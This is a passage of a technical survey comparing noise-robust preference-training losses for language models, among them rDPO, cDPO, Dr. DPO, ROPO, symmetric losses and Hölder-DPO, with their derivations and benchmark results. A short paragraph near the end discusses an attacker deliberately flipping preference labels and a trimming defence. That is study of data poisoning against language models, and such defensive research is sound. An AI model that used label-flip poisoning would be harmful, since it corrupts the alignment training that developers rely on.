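| rDPO | 0.24 | 1.01 | 0.12 |

rDPO makes a flipped label more harmful and a correct label more useful by the same absolute amount, and relies on correct labels being more common. That bargain works when many similar pairs share their evidence. On a pair that resembles nothing else in the dataset, there is no average to take, and the wrong label just wins by more. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that their updates are more aggressive in the wrong direction after a flip, and argue that the model still moves the right way faster on average.

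The correction increases variance. Flipping one label changes the slope of that pair's loss by 1 under DPO and by 1/(1 − 2ε) under rDPO, whatever the margin. The variance that flips cause is therefore 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as large under rDPO as under DPO, or 1.56 times at ε = 0.1 and 25 times at ε = 0.4.

The rDPO paper's variance bound is less reassuring than it looks. The paper drops the division by 1 − 2ε, which does not move the minimum, and shows that the remaining loss has variance ε(1 − ε)m², so bounded margins give a bounded variance. But dropping the divisor shrinks the useful signal by the same factor as the noise, so it does not change the ratio between them, which determines how much data the method needs.

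### Negative losses as a warning sign

Researchers knew long before rDPO that the corrected loss can be negative even when the original loss is positive. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) points this out, as does *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016), which extends the estimator to many classes under the name "backward correction". The 2016 paper also suggests a more conservative version that mixes the assumed noise with an assumption of no noise.

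rDPO estimates the clean DPO loss, which can never be negative. If the average rDPO loss on the training data falls well below zero, it is no longer an accurate estimate, probably because the model has started to fit individual labels.

In *To Smooth or Not?*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2021) give an extreme example, from ordinary classification, of correcting for too high a flip rate. On clean labels from Waveform, a small benchmark dataset, their classifier had a loss of 0.180. When they flipped 10, 20 or 30% of the labels and corrected for the true rate, the loss stayed close to that, at 0.198, 0.217 and 0.191. When they flipped only 10% but corrected for 30%, it fell to −61,893.

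*Label Noise* (2023) addresses a related problem by proposing a lower bound on the loss during training. Noisy labels imply a minimum loss that even a perfect model cannot beat, so a training loss below that minimum indicates overfitting. For rDPO, the natural lower bound on the average loss would be zero, but the rDPO experiments did not use one.

### The error bound and its assumptions

The theoretical case for rDPO is a guarantee about how much reward the trained model gives up compared with the optimal policy. With n preference pairs and d trained parameters, Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the gap is at most of order

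(1/(1 − 2ε)) · √(d/n)

Setting ε = 0 gives a bound for DPO on clean labels, which the paper describes as the first of its kind. Flips multiply this bound by 1/(1 − 2ε), so the number of pairs n must grow with the square of that factor to reach the same gap. The guarantee requires 1.56 times as many pairs at ε = 0.1, 2.8 times at 0.2, 6.25 times at 0.3 and 25 times at 0.4. For example, 10,000 pairs with 40% flips give the same guarantee as 400 clean ones.

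Changing the loss would not avoid this problem. For two responses of nearly equal quality, a label with flip rate ε carries only (1 − 2ε)² times as much statistical information about the margin as a clean label. Any method that has to estimate the margin from such labels is therefore affected to about the same degree.

The proof makes several assumptions:

- The policy is log-linear, which means that the score behind each response's probability is a weighted sum of fixed features. A language model fits this description roughly if training changes only its last layer.
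- The reference policy covers the features. The responses it generates must vary in every direction of the feature space, and the sampled pairs must too, since no label can teach the model about a feature on which the two responses never differ.
- True preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, labels flip independently at the same rate, and the developer knows that rate.

Full training of a language model breaks the log-linear assumption. The paper also gives a more general bound for neural networks, but that bound includes a term that does not shrink as data accumulates, so it no longer guarantees eventually reaching the right parameters. A large model also has far more parameters than any preference dataset has pairs, which makes √(d/n) too large to guarantee anything.

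The bound also has a large hidden constant, because it divides by the smallest slope of the logistic function over all margins the model could produce. The slope is 0.25 at a margin of zero and 0.00005 at a margin of 10. The formula therefore shows how the effect of noise grows with ε, but it can't be used to work out how many pairs a project needs.

More importantly for choosing a loss, the bound compares rDPO on noisy labels with DPO on clean labels. It doesn't cover DPO on noisy labels, which is the alternative available to a developer. The many-labels example suggests how that comparison would go. DPO fits a preference probability of 0.74 where the true value is 0.9, and more data doesn't remove this bias. rDPO removes the bias but increases variance, a tradeoff that is worthwhile with plenty of data per parameter but may not be with little.

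### Negative label smoothing

The two coefficients in the rDPO loss, (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε) and −ε/(1 − 2ε), add up to one, so they can be read as a soft label, though an unusual one because the second weight is negative. This makes rDPO the cDPO formula with a negative amount of smoothing. At ε = 0.1, the recorded preference counts as right with weight 1.125 and as wrong with weight −0.125. At ε = 0.4, the weights are 3 and −2.

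Wei and colleagues study this under the name "negative label smoothing". They prove that when flips are equally likely in both classes, the correction of Natarajan and colleagues is a special case of it. They were responding to a finding by Lukasik and colleagues (2020) that ordinary, positive smoothing helps with noisy labels. *Mitigating Label Noise through Data Ambiguation* (2023) describes the benefits as similar to those of loss correction. The finding is puzzling because positive smoothing should make things worse if negative smoothing is the mathematically correct response to flips.

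The answer depends on how much smoothing the task would benefit from without any flips. Let s be the share of the label that smoothing would ideally move to the other class on clean data. In the notation used here, Wei and colleagues show that the best share on noisy data is

(s − ε)/(1 − 2ε)

Flipped labels already act as smoothing, so less needs to be added to reach the ideal amount s. If s = 0.1 and the flip rate ε is 0.05, a little positive smoothing still helps. At ε = 0.1, the flips supply exactly the right amount and the plain loss is best. At ε = 0.2, they supply too much, and the best smoothing share is −0.17.

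Setting s = 0 in the formula gives the rDPO correction, a share of −0.33 at ε = 0.2. So rDPO applies the right correction only if DPO on clean labels would need no smoothing. That is doubtful, because DPO is known to overfit pairs with a single label, and a smaller correction than the true flip rate implies may work better in practice.

The image-classification results in the same paper only partly fit the theory. The experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with some labels replaced at random and smoothing settings ranging from strongly positive to strongly negative. With 60% noise, accuracy rose as the theory predicts, from 73.2% with the strongest positive smoothing to 75.3% with none and 77.4% with the strongest negative smoothing. With 20% noise, both extremes reached 88.9%, while no smoothing reached only 85.1%. The theory's formula gives a single best value,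 so it does not explain why smoothing in either direction helped equally.

Wei and colleagues found that negative smoothing worked much better after a warm-up with the ordinary loss. Networks tend to learn the patterns in clean labels first, and negative smoothing then strengthens the network's existing predictions, so starting with it risks strengthening wrong ones. The same schedule would be easy to try with rDPO, by training with ε = 0 before switching on the correction.

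Even at its best, the correction was far from the strongest method tested. In a separate comparison at 60% noise, negative smoothing reached 77.8%, while a method called ELR reached 88.9%.

### The same correction for other losses

The derivation doesn't depend on the particular form of the DPO loss, and Chowdhury and colleagues point out that it works for other losses too. They mention IPO and SLiC, which uses a hinge loss that is zero once the margin passes a threshold. They also give versions for ranking more than two responses and for training separate reward models.

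A corrected hinge loss is no longer convex, as Natarajan and colleagues note, so training may get stuck at a poor solution. The DPO loss avoids this because the correction, like cDPO's penalty, only adds a linear term.

IPO turns out to be the simplest case. With h for the log-ratio difference between the two responses, applying the correction to IPO's loss gives, up to a constant,

(h − 1/(2β(1 − 2ε)))²

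This is plain IPO with β multiplied by 1 − 2ε. The corrected loss keeps a finite target, so it avoids rDPO's problem with pairs that have a single label. Because the correction only rescales β, a developer who tunes β for IPO is also unknowingly tuning a correction for random flips.

For DPO, the equivalence is only approximate. When margins are small, E(m) is close to ln 2 + m²/8, so the DPO loss behaves like a squared loss and rDPO behaves like DPO with a smaller β. In the example with q = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, noisy labels reduce the log-ratio difference that DPO fits to 48% of its clean value. Multiplying β by 0.6 raises it to 79%, while rDPO restores it to 100%. DPO users can therefore get much of rDPO's correction by lowering β, which they already have to set.

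In *Inducing Robustness in a 2-dimensional Direct Preference Optimisation Paradigm*, Shashidhar, Ritik and colleagues (2025) apply the correction to 2D-DPO, a variant that scores segments of each response on qualities such as correctness and clarity. Their printed formula has the same loss in both terms, so it reduces to the uncorrected loss. The second term should swap the two responses. They consider flips of whole responses unrealistic in this setting and then turn to a noise model in which small errors shift the scores of individual segments.

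### The film-review experiment

The rDPO paper's main test is the film-review task with 40% flipped labels, on which cDPO did poorly. The table gives the mean reward for each method.

| Training steps | DPO, clean labels | DPO | cDPO | SLiC | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 400 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

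rDPO matched DPO on clean labels at every checkpoint. The reviews it generated also varied very little in score, with a standard deviation that rounds to 0.00, compared with 0.32 for DPO at 1,000 steps. A spread of 0.32 around a mean of 0.88 is about what one would see if 12% of DPO's reviews scored near 0 and the rest near 1. rDPO also had the highest reward within the DPO family across the sampling temperatures that the researchers tried. (A higher temperature makes a model's output more random.)

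The correction also helped in the two-stage method, where it raised the mean reward to 0.94, compared with 0.87 for smoothing and 0.99 on clean labels.

These results are impressive given that 40% of the labels are wrong, but the experiment suits rDPO better than real data would. The flips are random and occur at a known rate, as the method assumes. Before adding them, the researchers also labelled the higher-scoring review as preferred every time, so the true preference probability is 1 for every pair.

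This greatly changes the margin that minimizes each loss. With q = 1 and 40% flips, the observed share is 0.6. If the model pools evidence across similar reviews, a margin of 0.41 minimizes the DPO loss. Assuming cDPO and rDPO both ran with ε = 0.4, a margin of 0.08 minimizes the cDPO loss, while the rDPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows without limit. The final rewards follow the same order as these margins. In this task a model can hardly be too positive, so the method that moves furthest from the reference policy scores best.

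Two comparisons would show how much of the gain comes from the correction itself. The first is with DPO at a smaller β. The hyperparameter table lists β = 0.1 for the whole DPO family, and the approximation for small margins suggests that, with 40% flips, DPO at β = 0.02 would recover much of the difference. The second is a comparison of rewards at an equal distance from the reference policy. The objective DPO is meant to solve penalises that distance, but the results table lists only reward, so it does not show whether rDPO moved much further than necessary to reach 0.99.

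The experiment is also too short and too easy to expose rDPO's weaknesses. With 16 pairs per step, 1,000 steps amount to 1.6 passes through the data, which leaves little time to memorise individual labels. At the first checkpoint, rDPO had seen at most 3,200 pairs and was already at 0.99. By the 1/(1 − 2ε)² rule, those pairs carry about as much information as 128 clean ones. The task needs so little information that a 25-fold loss would not hurt performance.

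### The dialogue experiment

The test on Anthropic's helpful-harmless dialogues is closer to real use because the researchers added no flips, so the only noise was what the dataset already contained. The table compares rDPO's improvement in win rate with those already given for DPO and cDPO.

| Method | GPT-2 Large | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 22.2% | 45.8% |
| cDPO, ε = 0.1 | 18.3% | 39.2% |
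| rDPO, ε = 0.1 | 24.3% | 51.2% |

Llama-2-13B judged the responses for the smaller model and GPT-4 judged them for the larger one. The methods ranked in the same order under both judges, so the ranking is less likely to be a fluke than if it came from a single comparison. Still, the lead over DPO is 2.1 points in one case and 5.4 in the other, and the paper reports neither repeated training runs nor the number of prompts. With 500 prompts, a win rate near 50% would have a standard error of 2.2 points from sampling alone.

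The comparison with cDPO is less informative because Chowdhury and colleagues tuned ε only for rDPO. The flip rate in this dataset is unknown, so they trained rDPO with ε set to 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and kept 0.1 because the model trained with it predicted held-out preference labels best. They then used the same value for cDPO, but ε has opposite effects in the two losses, so the best value for one need not suit the other. As ε approaches zero, cDPO becomes DPO, so a search that included small values should have found a version of cDPO about as good as DPO. The 12-point gap on Llama-2-7B therefore overstates rDPO's advantage over smoothing, and the 5.4-point gap to DPO is more meaningful.

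The best value in the search was also the smallest one tried, so a still smaller correction might have done as well or better. The correction is mild at ε = 0.1. It adds 0.125 to each pair's weight, and for small margins it has much the same effect as lowering β from 0.1 to 0.08.

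## Losses that reduce the influence of pairs the model disagrees with

cDPO and rDPO shift every pair's gradient weight by a constant, so the pairs that most contradict the model still have the largest weights. Other uniform losses change the shape of the weight. As the model's disagreement with a label grows, the weight stops rising and usually falls. This protects the model from flipped labels, but it also slows learning from correct labels that the model still gets wrong.

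### The noisy-likelihood loss

Under the random-flip model, the recorded label has probability ε + (1 − 2ε)p. The negative logarithm of this is the noisy-likelihood loss, which cDPO only bounds from above:

L = −log[ε + (1 − 2ε)p]

*Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, which also named backward correction, calls this approach forward correction because it applies the noise to the model's prediction before comparing the result with the label.

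As m changes, p changes at the rate p(1 − p), so the gradient weight is

(1 − 2ε)p(1 − p) / [ε + (1 − 2ε)p]

The table gives the weights for ε = 0.1.

| Model's probability for the recorded label | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | Noisy likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.075 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.625 | 0.40 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.175 | 0.04 |

A pair with a flipped label falls in the top row once the model favours the truly better response by a margin of about 3. cDPO and rDPO shift the DPO weight of such a pair by a constant, which barely reduces its influence. cDPO removes about a tenth of the weight and rDPO adds 13%, while the noisy-likelihood loss removes 71%.

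The formula has a simple interpretation. If the model's probability p is right, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the recorded label matches the true preference:

(1 − ε)p / [ε + (1 − 2ε)p]

The gradient weight is this number minus p. Like cDPO, the loss therefore trains towards a soft label, but the soft label depends on what the model has learned from other pairs. With ε = 0.1, the soft label is 0.90 at p = 0.5, 0.99 at p = 0.95 and 0.32 at p = 0.05, whereas cDPO uses 0.90 in all three cases.

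At this flip rate, the weight peaks at 0.5 when p = 0.25, then falls towards zero as p decreases further. A flipped label's weight is at most (1 − ε)/ε times that of a correct label on the same pair, or 9 times here. Under DPO, the ratio was about 55 at a margin of 4. With 10% flips, there are nine correct labels for every flipped one, so the average push can't favour the worse response if unflipped labels always favour the better one. In the earlier example with a margin of 2, the average push is 0.05, compared with 0.02 for DPO and −0.06 for cDPO.

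With many labels per pair, the noisy-likelihood loss recovers the true preference probability, as rDPO does. The two losses differ when there are few labels. With only one label per pair and ε = 0.1, the noisy-likelihood loss never falls below 0.105 and its gradient shrinks as the margin grows, whereas the rDPO loss falls without limit. The developer still has to supply ε. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) builds on the same likelihood but gives each pair its own flip probability.

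### Dr. DPO

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, avoid the flip rate altogether. Their loss, Dr. DPO, replaces the average of the log-probabilities in a batch with a log-mean-exp:

L = −β′ log mean[exp(log p/β′)] = −β′ log mean[p^(1/β′)]

At the default β′ = 1, the loss is the negative logarithm of the average p in the batch. As β′ grows, it approaches the ordinary DPO loss.

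Dr. DPO multiplies each pair's DPO weight, 1 − p, by p^(1/β′) divided by the batch average of p^(1/β′). In a batch of four pairs with p = 0.95, 0.95, 0.5 and 0.05, setting β′ = 1 lowers the last pair's weight from 0.95 to 0.08 and raises the weight of each of the two well-fitted pairs from 0.05 to 0.08. With a smaller β′, pairs the model disagrees with lose more weight. The change is still uniform because β′ is the same for every pair, but a pair's weight now also depends on the rest of its batch.

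Dr. DPO's name refers to distributionally robust optimisation, which usually means training against an adversary that reweights the dataset, within a limited distance of the original, to make the loss as high as possible. Such an adversary would give more weight to badly fitted pairs, including those with flipped labels. Dr. DPO gives these pairs less weight. In a toy example, Wu and colleagues take two pairs with log-probabilities of −0.1 and −1.0, the second of them flipped. At β′ = 0.1, their weights are about 2 and 0. They call this a worst-case distribution, but this reweighting lowers the loss.

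Hanselle and colleagues give closed forms for both the best-case and worst-case losses, and Dr. DPO's loss matches the best-case form. In their framework, the best-case form suits data with correctable errors, and the worst-case form suits a model that may be used on different data after deployment. The best-case form is therefore sensible for flipped labels, although Dr. DPO's name suggests the worst case. DPO-PRO, from *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), instead uses an adversary that changes the preference probabilities to maximise the loss.

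The direction of the reweighting also limits what the theory guarantees. Wu and colleagues prove that the loss on an "ideal" reweighted dataset is at most the Dr. DPO loss plus a term that shrinks to zero as the dataset grows. But by Jensen's inequality, the Dr. DPO loss is never higher than the DPO loss on the same data, so the bound can't hold for every nearby dataset. The bound is useful only if the pairs the model fits well are also the correctly labelled ones.

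The main experiment trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's HH dialogues with up to 40% of labels flipped at random. Accuracy is the share of held-out pairs that the model ranks the same way the annotator did. The win rate is how often GPT-4 prefers the model's response to the dataset's chosen response.

| Method | Accuracy, 0% flips | Accuracy, 20% | Accuracy, 40% | Win rate, 0% | Win rate, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
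| DPO | 63.6 | 61.3 | 55.2 | 54.4 | 49.0 |
| rDPO | 64.4 | 62.5 | 57.1 | 52.2 | 53.5 |
| Dr. DPO | 66.2 | 64.2 | 58.8 | 56.7 | 61.7 |

Dr. DPO is the most accurate at every flip rate, but its accuracy falls almost as much as DPO's, by 7.4 points compared with 8.4. Most of its lead exists before any labels are flipped. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors already in the dataset, though the changed weights could also help for other reasons. Dr. DPO's win rate is harder to explain, because it rises by 5 points when 40% of the labels are flipped, even though accuracy falls. The table doesn't report the spread between training runs, so the 12.7-point lead over DPO at 40% flips should be treated with some caution.

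With 40% of preference labels flipped and the same β, the model trained with Dr. DPO had a divergence of 7.96 from the reference policy, compared with 8.32 for DPO. Dr. DPO's performance therefore can't be attributed to moving further from the reference policy, as rDPO's might be.

### Symmetric losses

At β′ = 1, minimising the Dr. DPO loss over a whole dataset is the same as maximising the average p, or minimising the average of 1 − p, which is known as the sigmoid loss. The two losses therefore have the same best solution, and their gradients on a batch differ only by a scale factor that depends on the batch.

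The sigmoid loss belongs to a family that classification researchers have long used against label noise. A loss is symmetric if ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m) equals a constant K for every margin. With random flips its average becomes

(1 − ε)ℓ(m) + εℓ(−m) = (1 − 2ε)ℓ(m) + εK

When the loss is symmetric, flipped labels scale it down and add a constant, and neither change moves the minimum. With unlimited data, the best solution is therefore the same at every flip rate ε below one half, so the developer doesn't need to know ε.

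*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies symmetric losses to preference training under the name SymPO. Besides the sigmoid loss, it tests the ramp loss, which falls linearly between margins of −1 and 1 and is flat outside that range, so a pair with a margin below −1 contributes no gradient. It also considers the unhinged loss, 1 − m, where m is the margin. This loss is both symmetric and convex because it gives every pair the same weight at every margin, but it has no lower limit.

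Symmetric losses preserve the order of the responses but not the strength of the preference. If 55% of labels favour response 1, DPO fits p = 0.55, where p is the model's probability that response 1 is preferred. The sigmoid loss keeps falling until p = 1, because a larger margin lowers the loss whenever most labels favour response 1. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues worried about infinite margins when all the labels on a pair agree. With the sigmoid loss, the best margin is infinite even when the labels are almost evenly split. In practice, the gradient shrinks as p approaches 1, so training will usually end well before p gets there.

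Nishimori and colleagues prove that the correct order is enough for the trained policy to earn more true reward than the reference policy, given unlimited data and a preference model, such as Bradley-Terry, in which the better response usually wins. They also claim to handle annotators whose errors favour one side, such as those who always prefer GPT-4's answers to GPT-3.5's, arguing that randomly swapping the two responses evens out the error rates. But swapping can't remove a bias towards one model's style, because the bias favours the same response in either position, and a model trained on such labels will learn the bias as a preference. Their proof needs errors that don't depend on the content of the responses, and they list content-dependent errors as future work.

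In a small test, networks learned to compare images of handwritten digits, with the digit's value as the true reward. Training used 10,000 pairs and lasted 100 epochs, long enough to memorise many labels. With 40% of the labels flipped, accuracy fell from 89.8% to 58.3% with the logistic loss that DPO uses, from 91.2% to 68.8% with the sigmoid loss and from 92.2% to 70.8% with the ramp loss. The unhinged loss is symmetric but reached only 77.7% without flips, so symmetry alone doesn't make a good loss.

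### ROPO: a mixed loss with filtering and resampling

Liang and colleagues had combined the sigmoid and DPO losses a year earlier in ROPO. Up to a constant, the loss is

L = [4α/(1 + α)²] · [−log p + α(1 − p)]

and the gradient weight is

[4α/(1 + α)²] · (1 − p)(1 + αp)

The factor in front keeps the largest possible weight at 1. With α = 14, the value in the main experiments, the weight is close to 1 at p = 0.5, about 0.40 at p = 0.05, and approaches about 0.25 as p approaches zero. The DPO term ensures that pairs the model strongly disagrees with still affect training. It also keeps margins finite when labels conflict. If 55% of labels favour response 1, ROPO fits a probability of 0.79, compared with 0.55 for DPO and 1 for the sigmoid loss.

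ROPO also alternates between training the model and dropping the share ρ of pairs with the highest loss, normally 20%. This rule comes from a constrained optimisation problem in which each pair has a weight between 0 and 1 and the weights must add up to the number of pairs to keep. The best solution gives each pair a weight of exactly 0 or 1. This step means ROPO is not purely a uniform modification, because it treats pairs differently according to their estimated reliability.

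Liang and colleagues argue that DPO is a poor basis for such a filter. In their example, 30% of labels are flipped, and two pairs, one labelled correctly and one flipped, each have a true preference probability of 0.6. A DPO model's probabilities must be within 4 percentage points of their final values to guarantee that the correctly labelled pair has the lower loss. With the sigmoid loss, being within 50 points is enough, because that loss drives the final probabilities to 0 and 1. Discarding the size of preferences therefore makes flipped labels easier to separate.

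Their measurements support this. They flipped some labels in TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit summaries, and trained Llama-2-7B on it. Among the 20% of pairs with the highest loss, 60% had flipped labels with ROPO, compared with about 34% with DPO. Both losses fall as p rises, so they would rank any one model's pairs identically, and the difference must come from training. Even with ROPO, 40% of the pairs the filter would remove had unflipped labels.

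Dropping a pair also drops its prompt, which may be important. ROPO therefore has the model write new responses to the filtered-out prompts, pairs each with the original responses, and labels the model's response as the worse one. It then adds back the candidate pair with the lowest loss. These labels will sometimes be wrong, particularly when the original response in the new pair is the one that lost the original comparison.

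An ablation with Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback shows how much each component contributes to the win rate.

| Method | 0% flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6 | 86.2 | 82.7 |
| ROPO loss only | 89.2 | 87.6 | 86.3 |
| Loss and filtering | 89.4 | 88.2 | 88.1 |
| Loss, filtering and resampling | 91.1 | 88.6 | 87.7 |

In this table, changing the loss adds 3.7 points at 40% flips and filtering adds another 1.7, although Liang and colleagues describe filtering as the most effective part. Without added flips, the new loss alone scores 1.4 points lower than DPO, but the DPO figure in that column comes from a published model, Zephyr-7B-β, so training differences may account for some of the gap.

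The full ROPO method does much better than DPO on TL;DR. With Mistral-7B, its win rate falls only from 79.0% to 75.8% as flips rise from 0 to 40%, while DPO's falls from 63.0% to 49.6%. Longer training also hurts DPO. At 20% flips, its win rate drops from 56.8% after one epoch to 48.6% after three, while ROPO's rises from 68.8% to 77.8%. ROPO's 16-point lead without added flips is too large to attribute confidently to noise, since its new training pairs could also help on clean data.

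Nishimori and colleagues provide a cleaner test of the losses alone. They trained Llama-3.2-3B for one epoch on 20,000 pairs from HH or UltraFeedback and had GPT-4o-mini judge the responses. They used ROPO's loss without the rest of its method, and they gave rDPO the true rate of added label flips.

| Loss | HH, 0% flips | HH, 40% flips | UltraFeedback, 0% flips | UltraFeedback, 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
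| DPO | 84.5 | 79.6 | 60.3 | 55.5 |
| rDPO | 84.4 | 79.7 | 60.4 | 55.2 |
| ROPO loss | 86.3 | 81.2 | 62.9 | 58.4 |
| Ramp | 85.5 | 79.7 | 61.2 | 59.5 |
| Sigmoid | 85.8 | 82.1 | 63.3 | 60.7 |

With 40% flips, the sigmoid loss beats DPO by 2.5 points on HH and 5.2 on UltraFeedback. About half of that lead is present without added flips. rDPO with the correct flip rate does no better than DPO, although it scored nearly perfectly on the film reviews. The ten random seeds apply to generating responses, so the averages don't capture variation between training runs. Still, rDPO with ε = 0 is the same loss as DPO, and their scores without added flips differ by only 0.1 points.

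### Hölder-DPO and the redescending property

If the weight a loss gives a pair falls to zero, a sufficiently implausible label has no effect on the model. Statisticians call such a loss redescending. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) defines this property using the influence function, which measures how far the trained parameters move when a tiny share of flipped pairs enters the data. For a redescending loss, that influence approaches zero as the model's implicit reward for the truly better response, which the flipped label records as rejected, grows without limit.

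Plain DPO fits the data by minimising the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure that is very sensitive to improbable observations. Fujisawa and colleagues replace it with a more robust divergence. Their Hölder-DPO loss is

L = −(1 + γ) mean[p^γ] + γ mean[p^(1 + γ)]

Differentiating this loss gives a gradient weight of γ(1 + γ)p^γ(1 − p)². At the default γ = 2, the weight is 0.375 at the start of training, when p = 0.5, and 0.014 at p = 0.05. The latter is about a seventieth of DPO's weight at the same p.

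With the default γ = 2, the Hölder-DPO loss for one pair is 2p³ − 3p². Its values at m and −m always add up to −1, so the loss is symmetric. It is as insensitive to the flip rate as the sigmoid loss, and it also drives every majority preference towards certainty.

Hölder-DPO can also estimate the flip rate. If the loss ignores flipped pairs, the model fits only the clean share of the data, and an extra scaling factor in the model estimates that share. The method then flags the estimated number of flipped pairs, choosing those with the lowest p. It assumes that a correctly trained model gives flipped labels a probability near zero. For a near tie with q = 0.55, a flipped label still has a probability of 0.45, so the assumption fails for the pairs that annotators find hardest.

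Fujisawa and colleagues tested flip rates from 10 to 40% on a version of the film-review task, and Hölder-DPO had the highest average reward at every rate. With 40% flips and γ = 2, its average reward was 0.94 and it estimated the flip rate at 24%. Of the pairs it flagged, 93% had flipped labels, so it found a little over half of all the flipped labels. Raising γ to 6 brought the estimate to 41%, but only 83% of the flagged pairs then had flipped labels.

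rDPO trailed in these runs, despite its near-perfect score on Chowdhury and colleagues' version of the task. Fujisawa and colleagues trained for three epochs, about twice as long, which may have given rDPO time to fit individual wrong labels.

Tests on larger models showed smaller gains. With 40% flips in OASST1, a multilingual dialogue dataset, the win rates were as follows.

| Loss | Ministral-8B | NeMo-12B |
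|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58.0 | 60.2 |
| rDPO | 57.4 | 59.9 |
| Dr. DPO | 60.6 | 62.0 |
| Hölder-DPO | 63.1 | 64.7 |

Hölder-DPO detected wrong labels almost perfectly on Golden HH, but that dataset is unusually favourable because GPT-4 wrote its preferred responses to replace low-quality ones, so the two responses in a pair probably differ in obvious ways. Using Hölder-DPO on the original HH dataset, the researchers estimated that about 25% of labels were wrong. When they read flagged examples, they often found that both responses complied with a harmful request the model should have refused. Since neither response is good, these look more like pairs without a meaningful winner than pairs with flipped labels.

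Removing the flagged pairs still improved every method, and DPO trained on the cleaned data beat Hölder-DPO trained on the original data. This suggests using the robust loss to find doubtful pairs and plain DPO for the final training.

### What the robustness proofs cover

Fujisawa and colleagues state that no earlier alignment method is redescending, and prove it for a list that includes DPO, IPO, cDPO, rDPO and Dr. DPO. The table above confirms this for DPO, cDPO and rDPO, whose gradient weights at ε = 0.1 approach 1, 0.9 and 1.125 rather than 0 as p falls to zero. IPO is worse because its gradient weight grows without limit.

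Fujisawa and colleagues give Dr. DPO the same nonzero limit as DPO, which is hard to reconcile with Dr. DPO's gradient. In the formula Wu and colleagues derive, each pair's weight contains the factor p^(1/β′), which goes to zero with p. Applying the loss to a single pair does give the nonzero limit, because the log-mean-exp then has no effect. The weights of the noisy-likelihood and sigmoid losses, which aren't on the list, also go to zero. Hölder-DPO is therefore probably not the only redescending option.

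"Provably robust" also means different things in different papers. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) compares the guarantees: rDPO has an error bound if the flip rate is known, Dr. DPO has a bound on a reweighted loss, Hölder-DPO limits the effect of outliers, and ROPO's proof shows only that its alternating procedure converges. None of these results shows that the method will find the flipped labels. Im and Li analyze DPO, IPO and SLiC, but leave noise-robust versions of DPO to future work.

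A defence against deliberate attacks needs a different kind of guarantee, because an attacker won't flip labels at random. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) studies an attacker who may flip any K labels. It uses the fact that a flip changes the slope of the DPO loss by the same amount at every margin. For a log-linear policy, the resulting shift in the gradient doesn't depend on the current parameters, so a defender can judge how much damage a flip could do without knowing the final model. The paper's Trim-K method removes the K pairs with the greatest impact, and a softer version reduces their weight. The bounds hold for every set of up to K flips and include the bias from the defence itself as a separate term.

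### The cost of discounting disagreement

The table compares the weight each loss gives a pair, relative to the weight it gives a pair with p = 0.5. The last column shows the fitted probability that response 1 is preferred under each loss, when a pair has many labels and 55% of them favour response 1.

| Loss | Weight at p = 0.01 | Weight at p = 0.05 | Weight at p = 0.95 | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
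| DPO | 1.98 | 1.90 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Noisy likelihood, ε = 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.68 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| ROPO loss, α = 14 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.79 |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 1, and sigmoid | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1 |
| Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 | 0.002 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1 |

A low p can also mean that the model is wrong. Suppose longer answers win in most of the dataset, but on one prompt the shorter answer is better. Training on the other pairs pushes this pair's margin below zero. DPO then increases the pair's weight until the model learns the exception, while Hölder-DPO soon gives the pair almost no weight. The same problem affects annotators who consistently want something that most others don't. Liang and colleagues kept a DPO term in their loss partly for this reason.

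It isn't clear how much this matters on clean data. Without added flips, ROPO's loss alone scored slightly below the published DPO model in the ablation by Liang and colleagues, but it and the sigmoid loss both beat DPO on the two datasets that Nishimori and colleagues used. The noisy-likelihood loss with a single ε looks like a sensible compromise, because it reduces the influence of pairs the model disagrees with but doesn't turn every slim majority into certainty. None of the main comparisons by Wu, Nishimori, Fujisawa and their respective colleagues includes it.

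Slow learning at the start is less of a concern than the formulas might suggest, because DPO margins begin at zero, outside the region where the weight almost vanishes. Dr. DPO has the same starting weight as DPO, and Wu and colleagues found that it learned faster in the early stages. ROPO's loss starts with about twice DPO's weight at α = 14. The noisy-likelihood, sigmoid and Hölder-DPO losses start with smaller gradients, which a developer can largely offset with a higher learning rate. The reduction is large with strong settings. For example, the noisy-likelihood loss starts with a weight of 0.1 when ε = 0.4, a fifth of DPO's.

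All of these losses except the unhinged loss are also non-convex in the margin. A language model's loss is already non-convex in its parameters, so this mainly removes theoretical guarantees. It also makes early training more important, because a model that first learns the wrong order will then give less weight to the labels that could correct it. Luo and colleagues start their own method from an ordinary DPO fit so that training begins where the loss mostly follows the labels.

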